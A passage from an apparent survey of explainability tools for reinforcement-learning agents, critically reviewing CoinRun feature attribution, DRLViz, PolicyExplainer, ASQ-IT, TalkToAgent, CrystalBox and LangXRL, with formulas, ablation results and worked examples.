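The trained agent was first estimated to fail about 1 level in 200, and in a later count of 10,000 levels it failed 0.73%. Hilton and colleagues stepped through a few of the failures and could usually explain them. In one, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw and hid it while the agent was in mid-air. The agent drifted too far to the right and couldn't avoid the buzzsaw when it reappeared. In another, the platform the agent was about to land on dropped below the edge of the picture, and the agent fell short. In a third, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, which made it step off a box and onto an enemy.

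An agent with a memory could have kept track of the hidden buzzsaw and the missing platform. Bad luck also contributed, because the agent samples its actions from the probabilities and sometimes draws an unlikely one. Hilton and colleagues describe these cases as cherry-picked, and the explanations come from reading the display frame by frame. Replaying the first jump with the enemy removed would have directly tested its explanation.

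Failures are easy to find in a recording because the episode ends badly. To find errors that did no visible harm, Hilton and colleagues filtered for steps that turned out much better or worse than the network's own estimate implied. Their measure, generalised advantage estimation, adds up the temporal-difference errors from the present step onwards, with less weight on later ones:

A(t) = δ(t) + γλ·δ(t+1) + (γλ)²·δ(t+2) + …

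δ(t) = reward + γ·V(t+1) − V(t)

Here V is the value estimate, γ is 0.999 and λ is 0.95. A long run of accurate estimates gives a score near zero.

The filter led to two frames in which the network had detected something that was not there. In one, the value rose from 95% to 98% for one step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, had activated the coin feature. In the other, the value fell from 94% to 85% for one step because the agent, drawn in grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, had activated the buzzsaw feature. If the value returned to its old level immediately afterwards, these two steps would score about −0.03 and +0.09. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's actions.

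This is a practical way to search a long recording, since nobody would notice a one-step blip by watching the video. But the display is least reliable on such frames. In the false buzzsaw frame, most features made large positive and large negative contributions at once, and a good part of the total, which the interface shows as a "residual", belonged to none of the named features. Hilton and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this behaviour.

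### Why a hazard can look like good news

Contributions sometimes have the wrong sign on ordinary frames too. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature made a positive contribution at one position and a negative one right next to it. Hilton and colleagues' best guess is that correlated inputs cause this. Their example is the end of a level, where a coin and a long wall always appear together.

Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same total whenever the coin and wall appear together, and training only rewards getting the total right. The minus sign therefore accurately describes how the second network treats the wall, but it doesn't mean that walls are bad for the agent.

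If someone removed the coin and left the wall, the first network's estimate would end up 1 point above its starting level and the second's 1 point below. A user inspecting recorded episodes can see that the contributions are +3 and −1, but the recordings have no frames that show the coin or the wall without the other.

### Checking the interface by editing the network

To find out whether the features did what their labels said, Hilton and colleagues removed some of them from the network. If v is the list of channel weights that defines a feature, the matrix

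P = I − v·vᵀ/‖v‖²

deletes whatever part of layer 2b's activity points in the direction of v and leaves the rest alone. They multiplied the weights of the next layer by P, so that the later layers no longer received the feature. Since each feature was almost a single channel, this came close to disconnecting that channel. They then ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had collided with when it failed.

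| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and did not increase any other kind of failure. This strongly supports the label, because removing a feature that detected platforms or walls would have caused other kinds of failure. The second edit gave less clear evidence. It increased collisions with enemies moving right eightfold, but enemies can turn round, so some of them may have been moving left when the agent needed to react.

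The network must have ways of detecting buzzsaws that the interface missed. When the buzzsaws were invisible, the original network hit one in 32.20% of levels (last row). Removing the buzzsaw feature should have done about as much damage if the network had no other means of detecting them, but it did about 39% as much. Repeating the edit raised this to around 50% at best before the agent's other abilities suffered.

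One candidate is the feature that Hilton and colleagues labeled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" in a longer list from the same layer. Removing a feature like that would probably also harm the agent's landings, which would fit the limit they ran into. The display is therefore better evidence that an input influences the output than that it doesn't. The buzzsaw probably matters if its feature is active and marked as bad news, but it may still affect the output through a feature with a different label when that one is inactive.

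### The diversity hypothesis

The same method worked badly on a network trained on only 100 levels. The network's value estimate climbed smoothly through each episode, which suggests that it had memorised how many steps were left, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects. To explain this, Hilton and colleagues proposed the diversity hypothesis, which states that a network generally develops features people can interpret if and only if its training situations vary enough. The hypothesis applies separately to each level of abstraction, such as colour patterns, objects or the rules of the game.

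CoinRun fits this description quite well. It randomises where objects are, and the readable features were the ones that locate objects. It draws the objects from a small set of pictures, and the earliest layers seemed to contain mostly memorised colour patterns. Its rules never change, and the later layers contained mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher. The hypothesis assumes that a network that can succeed by memorising doesn't need general features, and that people can only interpret features that are fairly general.

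To test the idea, Hilton and colleagues trained 14 networks, two for each of seven training set sizes from 100 to 100,000 levels. Two researchers then scored eight features from each network without being told how many levels it had been trained on. They judged whether each feature consistently responded to the same kind of object and whether its contributions to the value made sense. The results in the table are averaged over the two networks, and the feature scores are also averaged over the two researchers.

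| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on, so training performance did not show the difference between them. Between 1,000 and 30,000 training levels, interpretability and success on unseen levels rose together. Below 1,000, success improved from 63% to 74% while the interpretability score stayed low. The interpretability scores were also noisy. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75% interpretable.

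Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that they could sometimes guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the value curve, and that they stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear. They call the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven". Another weakness is that the scoring rule penalises features that rely on background objects. A network that navigates by the scenery would score badly even if a researcher understood exactly what it was doing. Some of the link between interpretability and generalisation therefore comes from the scoring rule itself.

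*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) supports part of the argument. In most games, agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels became competent at the first several. When the levels came in random order, almost nothing the agents had learned carried over. This confirms that a lack of variety encourages memorising, but the experiment did not examine the networks' features.

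*Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) studies networks trained to predict CoinRun's reward instead of playing the game. The networks made few errors on test data but badly mispredicted the reward in unfamiliar situations, and standard interpretability tools didn't clearly show what they were computing. Random levels evidently don't guarantee interpretable features. But predicting a reward is a narrower task than playing, and Hilton and colleagues had already said that variety is not enough if a feature isn't useful for the task.

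### When the influential input lies in the past

A memory would have helped the CoinRun agent handle the hidden buzzsaw, but it would also have made the agent harder to inspect, because an overlay on the current frame doesn't show what the agent remembers. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019), one of the five visual toolkits in Saulières's survey, provides an interface for inspecting agents with memory.

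Their agent moves through a room in a 3D simulator based on the game Doom and sees only what is in front of it. It has to collect green armour, red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere in that order, and picking up anything out of order ends the episode. Its memory is a list of 128 numbers between −1 and 1. At every step the network computes a new list from the old one and the current image, then chooses the action from the new list alone.

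DRLViz displays the agent's whole memory as a heat map, with a row for each number and a column for each step, up to 525 steps. Negative values are blue, positive values orange and values near zero grey. Dragging a slider along the heat map updates the other views, which show the agent's image, the action probabilities and a map of the agent's path. The user can narrow the heat map to certain steps by selecting a stretch of time or circling part of the path map. The user can then sort the rows, for instance by how much they changed, and lay a timeline such as "item in view" over them to look for a match.

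One of these timelines is meant to show how unsure the agent is, on a scale from 0 to 1. It plots 1 minus the variance of the action probabilities. With five actions that variance cannot exceed 0.16, so by this formula a completely certain agent still scores 0.84. Users can compare moments within an episode but cannot read the values as absolute levels of uncertainty.

Three researchers experienced in reinforcement learning used DRLViz to study this agent. One of them found a row that switched from blue to orange when the green armour came into view and stayed orange, which he interpreted as a record of having seen the green armour. In another episode, the row started out grey. The replay showed no armour in view at the start of that episode, whereas the first had begun with the red armour in view. He therefore changed his interpretation to "has seen an armour". He extended it again because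 the row stayed orange after the agent had collected the green armour. Looking at several episodes helped him correct a wrong guess, though his label became vaguer with each correction.

Another researcher, who had designed the agent, found two rows that seemed to record that it had collected the health pack. They became active four steps before it collected the pack, which is at least as consistent with recording that it was about to. He also noticed that the agent had entered the same dead end twice, turning right for almost 15 steps to get out, and concluded that it did not remember dead ends. All three researchers came to believe that the agent pursues one item at a time and remembers which items it has collected, but not where it saw the others.

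Jaunet and colleagues rightly present such findings as hypotheses to test outside the interface, since the heat map shows that a number is large but not that the action depends on it. They argue that modern training methods make large but unused values unlikely. In a simpler task, where the agent's memory held 512 numbers, they set the less active half to zero. Over 100 episodes the agent survived 494 steps on average instead of 504 and collected as many health packs as before. So it could do without half of its memory, but without a comparison in which a random half is removed, the test doesn't show that activity is a good guide to which numbers the agent needs.

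DRLViz also leaves a gap between a row of the memory and the past observation that set it. The memory tools of 2025 and 2026 address this gap with measurements and experiments, and none of them is an obvious successor to DRLViz as an interface for browsing episodes. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, follow gradients from the current Q-values back through the memory to the pixels of every earlier frame. The share of an observation at time t in the estimate at time n is

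share(t) = Σₐ ‖∂Q(n, a)/∂o(t)‖ ÷ Σᵢ Σₐ ‖∂Q(n, a)/∂o(i)‖

where o(t) is the observation, a runs over the actions, i runs over all the observations up to n, and the bars add up the absolute values over all the pixels. They average this over many episodes to avoid picking a misleading example.

Wang and colleagues' ten games come in pairs, with one version hiding information and the other showing everything the agent needs in the current frame. When the current frame shows everything, earlier frames should have no share. But the first two thirds of the episode had a significant share with all seven types of memory tested, which Wang and colleagues call value smearing. An interface that listed the past frames behind a decision would therefore show many that the agent doesn't need. The list would still be correct, because the network is sensitive to those frames.

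Gradients only describe the effect of tiny changes, so Wang and colleagues also made larger ones. Adding noise to a single past frame could change the policy's preferred action many steps later. Shuffling the first few frames of an episode could do the same, even though each frame was itself normal. These lasting effects make irrelevant history a practical concern.

Erasing the memory at a chosen moment is a cruder test but easier to interpret. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) applies it to a simulated air hockey defender that loses sight of the puck after a tenth of a second. Some pairs of shots reach the same point when the puck disappears and then head for opposite sides of the goal, so only the puck's earlier movement reveals where to go. Erasing the memory as the puck disappeared sharply reduced the defender's performance over 225 shots, but erasing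 it while the puck was still visible had no effect.

That experiment shows when the policy needs its memory, but not which observations it needs to remember. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) comes closer to identifying them, using a robot policy that receives its past as video. The experiments changed only the earlier frames and kept the current observation and the instruction fixed. Hiding frames disrupted the policy only when they contained evidence needed for the decision. Splicing in a segment from a different episode made the robot act on the events in that segment. A policy that stores its past as video is easier to test this way than one that compresses it into 128 numbers, because the user can see and replace each frame.

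## Asking questions of a policy

Stepping through a recording works well when the user knows which moment to look at. Someone who wants to know when a car changes lanes, or why it stayed in a slow lane, could watch hours of driving before finding a useful example. Several interfaces therefore take a question from the user and return a rule, a chart, a video clip or a written answer.

### What each question asks for

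Someone who asks "Why did the car brake?" may be asking which inputs led to the decision, such as a pedestrian 12 metres ahead, or about its consequences, such as avoiding a collision that would probably have happened if the car had driven on. Neither answer implies the other. For example, a policy could brake in response to a shadow and happen to avoid a pedestrian.

An answer to "Why not another action?" must identify a difference that would have led to the other action. For example, the pedestrian's distance explains why a car braked gently instead of hard only if the car would have braked hard at a different distance. An answer to a "when" question must give a condition that is true where the agent takes the action and false where it doesn't, so a few examples are not enough.

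A "what if?" question can be about an input or an action. The system can work out what the car would do if the pedestrian were further away just by running the policy on the changed observation. It needs a simulator or an estimate of future reward to work out what would have happened if the car had not braked.

| Question | What a correct answer contains | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | The inputs that the choice depended on, or what the agent stood to gain | Inputs or consequences |
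| Why not another action? | An input difference that would have changed the choice, or a difference between the two actions' results | Inputs or consequences |
| When does the agent take this action? | Conditions that separate the situations where it does from those where it doesn't | Inputs |
| What if this input were different? | The policy's output for the changed observation | Inputs |
| What if the agent had acted differently? | The events and rewards that would have followed | Consequences |

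### Rules from a decision tree: PolicyExplainer

*Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2022) presents PolicyExplainer, an interface that answers the first three questions for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning. It takes from the trained agent a list of states (complete descriptions of a situation), the named features of each state, the action the agent takes there, and the Q-value of every available action.

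The interface sorts the states by how costly a careless choice would be:

C(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − average over a of Q(s, a)

Each state has a row of rectangles, one per action, shaded by Q-value. The user clicks the agent's chosen action to ask "why?", drags from it to another action to ask "why not?", and clicks an action's icon to ask "when?".

Mishra and colleagues train a decision tree to reproduce the policy's choices, and the system uses this tree to answer questions. The tree tests one feature at a time against a threshold until it reaches an action. For a "why" question, the system follows the state's path through the tree and combines the tests into a rule that gives a range for each feature. If the path requires a speed of at least 5 and a speed below 8, the rule gives a speed between 5 and 8. For "why not", the system finds the most similar state in which the policy takes the other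 action and shows the rules for both states. For "when", it shows the three rules for that action that cover the most states.

One worked example uses Taxi, the passenger-delivery task from the discussion of Shapley values, which has 500 states and four features. An invented user called Gary picks State 31, where the passenger and the destination are both south of the taxi and the policy moves south. States 28, 29 and 30 differ from it only in the destination, and the policy moves south in those too. These four states cover every possible destination in Taxi, so Gary can conclude, without relying on the tree, that the destination doesn't affect the action here.

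Gary then checks the Q-values. Moving south has the highest value, but north and east are close behind because one step the wrong way and back loses only about 2 points, compared with the 20 earned for a delivery. The small gap therefore doesn't mean that the inputs hardly matter to the choice.

Finally, he clicks on the action to ask why the taxi moved south. The interface shows a rule that depends on the taxi's position and the passenger's location, along with the taxi's current subgoal, which is to pick up the passenger. Gary has learned about the inputs from the rule and about the consequences from the Q-values.

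The "why not" question is more useful when the agent does something strange. In a second example, a robot has room for two boxes, but its designers trained it to carry only one at a time. Gary, who doesn't know this, sees the robot move east from a square with a box on it and asks why it didn't pick the box up. The rule for moving east requires a remaining capacity of 1, and the rule for picking up a box requires 2. He then asks when the robot picks up boxes, and the answer confirms that it does so only when empty. The interface correctly identifies remaining capacity as the input behind this behavior, but the rules don't cover the training that caused it.

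Mishra and colleagues deliberately overfitted their trees, and each one agrees with its policy in at least 99% of the states. They conclude that the explanations are highly accurate, but a tree can choose the same actions as a policy for different reasons. In the earlier example of the car that passes two road signs, either the arrow or the distance is enough to identify the sign. A tree could therefore predict every turn from the distance even if the network used only the arrow. The tree's rule would then include an input that the policy doesn't use.

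This problem is less serious in Taxi because the 500 states include every combination of features. It matters more in Mishra and colleagues' medical example, where the policy recommends one of four HIV treatments based on six measurements, such as the amount of free virus and the number of infected cells. The tree for this policy covers 568 states. Mishra and colleagues deliberately overfitted the tree, so its high score on those states is little evidence of how well it would do on a new patient.

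The medical example also shows a weakness in the "why not" answers. The system measures similarity as the straight-line distance between two lists of feature values, so the result depends on the features' units. Unless someone rescales the features, a virus count in the thousands will outweigh a measurement that runs from 0 to 1, and the "most similar" patient could differ greatly in the second measurement.

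### Searching for behaviour: ASQ-IT

*ASQ-IT* searches recorded episodes for clips that match a user's query and returns video of the policy itself, which avoids the risk of misleading the user with a substitute for the policy.

In pilot studies, the designers first let people type whatever they liked. Many requests were too vague to search for, such as "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log", about an agent that plays the arcade game Frogger. They then tried a written template and finally settled on drop-down menus, which the user fills in to describe how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. The menus for a highway driving agent allow 30,000 different queries.

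Each menu item is a predicate, a statement that is true or false in any given frame, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car". A domain expert chooses the predicates and writes a short function to evaluate each one. Suppose the user wants clips in which the car starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4 and stays behind another car throughout. The system translates the menu choices into the formula

(lane-1 ∧ behind) ∧ X(behind U lane-4)

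where ∧ means "and", X means "from the next frame" and U means "until". This notation is linear temporal logic, which engineers use to specify how a system should behave over time. If the user changes the constraint from "stays constant" to "changes", the system looks instead for lane changes during which the car is at some point no longer behind anyone.

To search, the system converts the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the recording frame by frame and tracks how much of the formula the frames have satisfied. When the automaton accepts, the system has found the end of a matching clip and reads backwards to find the beginning. According to the 2023 version of *ASQ-IT*, the search reads the recording at most twice, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the library.

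The clips give only indirect evidence about inputs. The Frogger agent sometimes hopped backwards for no apparent reason, and a user might suspect that it retreats only when a car blocks the way. A query for backward hops with a clear road ahead can test this. One matching clip disproves the suspicion but doesn't show what made the agent retreat, because the other cars, the logs and the frog's position vary from clip to clip.

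The predicates also differ from the policy's inputs. The highway agent receives the positions and speeds of nearby cars, but "behind" compares only positions within a lane, so it can be true whether the gap is large or small. If the agent changes lanes because the gap is closing quickly, a user choosing from these predicates can't isolate that cause. An empty result may mean either that the policy never behaves that way or that the situation never arose in the recorded episodes.

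### Routing questions with a language model: TalkToAgent

A language model lets users phrase questions in their own words, but it may select an analysis that answers a different question. In TalkToAgent, a model called the coordinator reads the question and picks an analysis tool. Other models write, check and debug any code the tool needs, and describe the results. Kim and colleagues demonstrate the system on a policy that controls two pumps to hold the lower two of four connected water tanks at target levels. Its inputs are the four water levels and two errors, which measure how far the lower tanks are from their targets.

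The system answers questions about inputs using DeepSHAP, which quickly approximates Shapley values for neural networks. When asked which variable contributed most at 4,020 seconds, it reported that the error in tank 2 contributed +5.8 to the action for pump 1, and that the error in tank 1 contributed −1.35 to the action for pump 2. It added that the agent was adjusting pump 1 to correct tank 2. That last claim is about what the agent was trying to achieve, but DeepSHAP only measures how much each input influenced the action.

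The system sends questions about expected outcomes to a simulator, which predicts what will happen if the policy continues. The system then splits the predicted reward by time and by goal, such as keeping tank 1 on target or avoiding abrupt changes to the pumps. A user can see, for example, that the policy corrects tank 2 before tank 1.

TalkToAgent also answers three kinds of "what if" question. The user can fix the pumps at chosen voltages for a while, replace the policy with a simple rule, or ask for a different style of control. For a more "conservative" style, the system smooths the original sequence of actions:

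new(t) = new(t − 1) + α·(old(t) − new(t − 1))

With α = 0.3, a sudden jump from 2 to 6 volts becomes a rise to 3.2 volts, then 4.04, and so on. An engineer who asks for conservative control may instead want the tanks kept well below overflowing.

All three change what the agent does but don't alter its observations. TalkToAgent therefore has no tool for a question like "Would pump 1 have run more slowly if tank 2 had been at its target?" The closest is DeepSHAP, but a contribution of +5.8 doesn't give the voltage the policy would have chosen.

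Kim and colleagues report that TalkToAgent matched questions to tools with 96.7% accuracy using the language model GPT-4.1. They prepared 90 questions, 20 for each of four types and 10 for the fifth, and ran the test ten times. They counted a result as correct if the coordinator picked the intended type. In their detailed results, accuracy was 97.5% with example questions in the instructions and 96.6% without them, neither of which exactly matches the reported 96.7%. Either way, the coordinator misrouted about three questions in 90. Most of these were requests like "keep the same action", which fit more than one type.

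This is good evidence that the coordinator can sort clear questions into five categories. Each of the 90 questions belonged to one of those categories, so the test doesn't show what happens when an engineer asks for something the system can't do. The score also doesn't measure whether the selected tool works, because a question sent to the right tool counts as correct even if that tool is faulty. Kim and colleagues later corrected an error in their code for Shapley values that the routing score could not have revealed. The correction slightly changed the published contributions.

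The score also doesn't cover the written explanation, which Kim and colleagues assessed only by reading examples. In one example, the user asks why the controller doesn't do the opposite for 200 seconds, to prevent the level in tank 1 from first moving the wrong way. Kim and colleagues interpret the simulation as showing that this immediately reduced the problem in tank 1 but worsened it in tank 2 and led to poorer control overall. The generated answer in their supplement omits the benefit in tank 1, which the user had asked about. According to that answer, the change made control worse both immediately and in the long run.

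### Database queries and written templates

The system by Terra and colleagues, which uses a language model only to interpret the question, stores 10,000 steps of recorded behaviour in a database. When a user asks an agent that controls mobile-phone antennas "When will you uptilt?", the model writes a database query to retrieve the moments when the agent tilted an antenna upwards. Ordinary code then summarises the results:

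1. It replaces each number with a level such as "low" or "medium".
2. It groups similar moments together.
3. Within each group, it keeps the most common combinations of levels until they account for a set share of the moments, which was 70% in most of the later tests.
4. It lists every feature that has the same level in all the moments that remain.

A fixed template turns these lists into sentences. The answer about the antenna begins with one set of conditions under which the agent tilts it upwards: interference is below medium, throughput is low, and signal quality, signal strength and current tilt are low to medium. Further combinations follow, joined by "or".

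Terra and colleagues also tried three language models for the writing step, two versions of DeepSeek and one of Mixtral. All three left out some of the information and had flaws in their presentation. The template avoids these problems, but the summary it receives can still misrepresent the policy.

One cause is the use of levels. If the agent switches actions at a signal strength in the middle of "low", the same condition can appear as the reason for two different actions. This happened for about three conditions on average with two levels per feature, and for fewer than one with six.

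The summary also drops rare situations, which can be the important ones. For a car, it might leave out a pedestrian stepping into the road. Terra and colleagues converted their explanations into rules and let the rules control the agent. The rules performed poorly at balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, which Terra and colleagues attribute to wrong actions in a few critical states.

The system's explanations can also include inputs that the policy ignores. If throughput happened to be low every time the agent tilted the antenna upwards, "throughput is low" would appear in the explanation even if the policy ignored throughput. As with ASQ-IT, users can't tell from the recordings alone whether an input influenced an action or just coincided with it.

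With six levels, the rules predicted the policy's action about 80% of the time on the recordings used to produce them, averaged over the four tasks. The explanations nevertheless read like firm rules. Terra and colleagues don't report how often the language model wrote the correct database query. If the query retrieved the wrong moments, the template would describe the wrong behaviour just as fluently.

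### Different actions, same list of inputs

Even a correct list of influential inputs may not answer the user's question. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) illustrates this with video streaming. A streaming service divides a video into chunks a few seconds long, and a policy chooses the quality of each chunk before the service sends it. The policy's inputs include the sizes of recent chunks, how long they took to arrive and how much unplayed video the viewer's device has stored. The reward goes up with picture quality and down with changes in quality and with stalling, when playback stops to wait for more video.

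Patel and colleagues compared two moments with similar recent histories, where the policy chose medium quality at the first and high quality at the second. They applied LIME, which makes small changes to the inputs and fits a weighted sum to the resulting outputs. The inputs with the largest weights serve as the explanation. At both moments, and for both medium and high quality, these were recent chunk sizes, arrival times and the reserve. The list therefore doesn't explain why the policy preferred one quality to the other, or why its preference changed.

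Their alternative is to explain actions by their expected consequences, with the total future reward split into its parts:

Q(s, a) = Q_quality(s, a) + Q_change(s, a) + Q_stalling(s, a)

At the first moment, high quality would have led to more stalling, which outweighed the better picture. At the second, stalling was unlikely, so high quality was the better choice. Both answers are in terms that a network operator already uses.

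CrystalBox gets these estimates from a separate network, trained on the results of running the policy on recorded internet conditions. Some runs begin with an action the policy would not normally take, so that the network also learns about alternatives. On recordings not used in training, the network predicted all three parts of the reward more accurately than two methods that simulated possible futures. It took less than 10 milliseconds, which is fast enough for interactive use.

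Consequences can also reveal problems that a list of inputs would miss. Patel and colleagues describe an operator whose policy keeps lowering the picture quality even when the connection seems good. With a penalty weight of 100 for stalling, the risk of stalling was the main reason for these drops. With weights of 25 and 10, there were fewer drops and stalling was less often the main reason. The operator can therefore fix the problem by changing the reward, a solution that knowing the policy uses arrival times would not have suggested.

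The case against input explanations in general is weaker, because Patel and colleagues tested one method on one pair of moments and only hypothesise that other input-based methods would fail in the same way. The problem could be that the method lists inputs without their values. Suppose the policy chooses high quality whenever the last chunk arrived in under 0.8 seconds. Arrival time would top the list at both moments, but a rule like PolicyExplainer's would also show that it was 0.9 seconds at the first and 0.7 at the second, which explains why the action changed.

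Integrated gradients could also compare the two moments directly, by using the first as the baseline for the second. The attributions would then add up to

P(high quality at the second moment) − P(high quality at the first moment)

and any input with the same value at both moments would receive exactly zero. This would divide the change in the policy's preference among the inputs that actually differed. As before, the path could include histories that never occur on a real connection.

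Explanations by consequences don't establish why a policy chose an action, because the estimates come from a separate network. Suppose a policy chose medium quality because of a quirk in how it processes chunk sizes, and this happened to prevent stalling. CrystalBox would still show that medium quality led to less stalling. The user could reasonably conclude that the choice was sensible, but not that less stalling was the reason for it.

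If the same action is likely to cause stalling at one moment and not at the other, the observations must account for the difference, because the predicting network has no other information about the two moments. Patel and colleagues suggest making such predictors interpretable with input-based methods, which would show which inputs the predictor associates with stalling. To find out whether the policy relies on the same inputs, the user would have to change them and run the policy again.

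## Editing what the agent observed: the LangXRL system

LangXRL lets a user change a recorded observation and run the policy again. Wu and colleagues designed it after half-hour video interviews with ten practitioners. The interviewees used explanation tools to catch faults in a policy, to learn the limits of their own methods and to help end users decide when to rely on an agent. They also had many complaints about these tools.

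### Four faults in existing tools

Wu and colleagues group the complaints into four categories. "Simplism" means explaining a policy through a simpler model that imitates it, such as a decision tree. One interviewee's tool did this, and it gave trivial explanations for simple moves and obviously wrong ones for sophisticated moves.

"Parochialism" means failing outside a narrow range of situations. One tool worked on the first level of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge but not on all games, because it had to reduce each situation to yes-or-no features.

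"Subjectivism" comes from training the explaining model on explanations written by people. In one case a car sped up, and the tool's explanation was that the car expected the next traffic light to turn green and not stay green for long. The interviewee doubted that the policy could infer this and suspected that the road simply went downhill, though that was also a guess. Another interviewee had firmer evidence, having seen a tool give similar explanations for opposite decisions in two similar situations.

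"Formalism" means answering in a form that takes effort to read. One developer had to explain how saliency maps work every time they showed one to end users. Another warned that users without the patience or background to follow an explanation tend to believe it and rely on it too much.

Each interviewee appears under exactly one of these names, so the evidence for each fault comes from only two or three people. However, Wu and colleagues looked up which methods had caused the complaints, which makes their account of the causes more credible.

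Four design rules came out of the interviews. A tool should reflect the policy's actual reasoning, use an easily understood format such as ordinary language, work in all scenarios and with most learning algorithms, and let users choose what to investigate. The first two rules partly conflict, because a short sentence has to leave out most of what influenced the policy.

### A session

The user first picks one of two tasks. One is driving in a simulated town, where trained policies control 150 cars among 30 pedestrians. The other is a small battle in StarCraft II, where policies control the units on one side. The user then drags a slider to a time step and clicks on an agent, and a sentence appears below the scene. Wu and colleagues give the example "I observed a pedestrian is moving rightward, so I brake to avoid the pedestrian."

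A row of sketches next to the scene shows the most recent time steps. Influential steps have a darker background and a thicker line connecting them to the present. Clicking on a sketch opens a list of what the agent observed at that step, with the important entries in bold. If the user overwrites an entry, LangXRL recomputes and displays the agents' behaviour. To save time, the user can instead press "play" and watch the episode with sentences only at the important decisions.

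Wu and colleagues don't specify whether LangXRL recomputes later observations when a developer edits a past step. Suppose a developer moves the pedestrian two metres back from the road, three steps before the car braked. LangXRL could keep the later observations as recorded and run the policy on the altered history, which would test the influence of that one past input. The pedestrian would then jump two metres between one frame and the next, which the policy may never have encountered. Or LangXRL could restart the simulator from the altered moment to predict what would have happened. The car might then act differently straight away, and everything it observed afterwards could change too.

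They also don't explain how an edited entry gets back into the observation when the observation is a camera image. If the list shows the pedestrian's position as a number, something has to redraw the image with the pedestrian in the new place. Editing is simpler in the battle task because the user can change a number in the observation directly. The benchmark behind the task, introduced in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), gives each agent a list of numbers for every unit in sight, including its distance, relative position, health and shield.

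### Building the influence graph

To decide which steps and entries to highlight, LangXRL first has to find the objects. It uses Mask R-CNN, a neural network that labels the objects in an image and marks the pixels belonging to each. For every object this produces a grid m with a 1 at each of the object's pixels and a 0 elsewhere. LangXRL then masks the object in the observation o:

o′ = o·(1 − m)

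This sets the object's pixels to zero and leaves a black silhouette. The system then runs the policy on the history with o′ in place of o and measures the object's influence as the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the old and new action probabilities. As with blurring, a policy with memory can still rely on earlier frames.

In the battle task, if the policy receives the benchmark's usual lists of numbers instead of pixels, the natural equivalent of blacking out a unit is to set all of its numbers to zero. *Qatten* (2020), which presents a method for training teams of agents, reports that an agent also receives zeros for a unit that is dead or out of sight. A policy trained this way has often encountered zeroed units, so its response to one is easier to interpret than its response to a black silhouette. The resulting score measures how much it matters that the unit is present instead of dead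 or out of sight.

To include the past, the system could mask an object in all earlier frames. Wu and colleagues reject this for two reasons. First, it would miss indirect influence. If a pedestrian causes the car in front to brake, and the agent brakes because of that car, masking the pedestrian still leaves the braking car in view. Second, it would be slow, because the computation grows with k·T², where k is the number of objects and T is the number of time steps.

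Their alternative is a graph with one layer per time step and one node per object in each layer. An edge connects an object to an object in the next layer if masking the first changes the behaviour of the second by more than a threshold. The edge's weight is the size of that change.

Wu and colleagues estimate that this takes k·T maskings. For ten objects (k) and 100 steps (T), that is 1,000 maskings instead of 100,000. But each masking requires a calculation for every object that might respond, so the real figure is probably closer to k²·T, or 10,000, which is still a tenth of the original.

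LangXRL then scores each past object by its maximum flow to the agent's decision. If each edge is a pipe whose capacity is its influence value, the maximum flow is the most water that could get from the object to the decision through the whole network. These scores determine which steps and entries the interface highlights.

To write the sentence, the system picks the object that most influenced the decision and the object that the decision most influenced. It then finds the path with the largest total weight between each object and the agent, and follows it to see what the object did. It puts the results into a template of the form "I observed [the first object and what it was doing], so I [the decision] to [the change in the second object]". Kim and colleagues note that Hayes and Shah had already used templates in 2017 to answer questions about robots' behaviour.

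### A worked example

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road, and two steps later the agent brakes. A lead car is driving between them. The graph has four edges:

- from the pedestrian at step 1 to the lead car at step 2: 0.5
- from the lead car at step 2 to the agent at step 3: 0.3
- from the pedestrian at step 1 to the pedestrian at step 2: 0.7
- from the pedestrian at step 2 to the agent at step 3: 0.2

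The lead-car route can carry 0.3 and the route through the pedestrian's own next state can carry 0.2, because the second edge of each route is the bottleneck. The maximum flow from the pedestrian at step 1 is therefore 0.5. At step 2, the lead car scores 0.3 and the pedestrian 0.2, so the system selects the pedestrian at step 1 as the most influential object.

To describe what the pedestrian did, LangXRL now uses the total weight of each path instead of the flow. The total is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 through the lead car and 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 through the pedestrian, so LangXRL chooses the pedestrian path. The sentence will say that the agent observed a pedestrian moving and braked. It won't mention the lead car, although more of the flow went through it.

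A user would probably conclude that the agent brakes for pedestrians, but according to the graph, it responds more strongly to the car in front. If the lead car turned off and the next pedestrian stepped out onto an empty road, the agent might brake too late. The user can check for this by opening step 2, where the lead car has the higher score, and removing each object in turn, but nothing in the sentence suggests that this is necessary.

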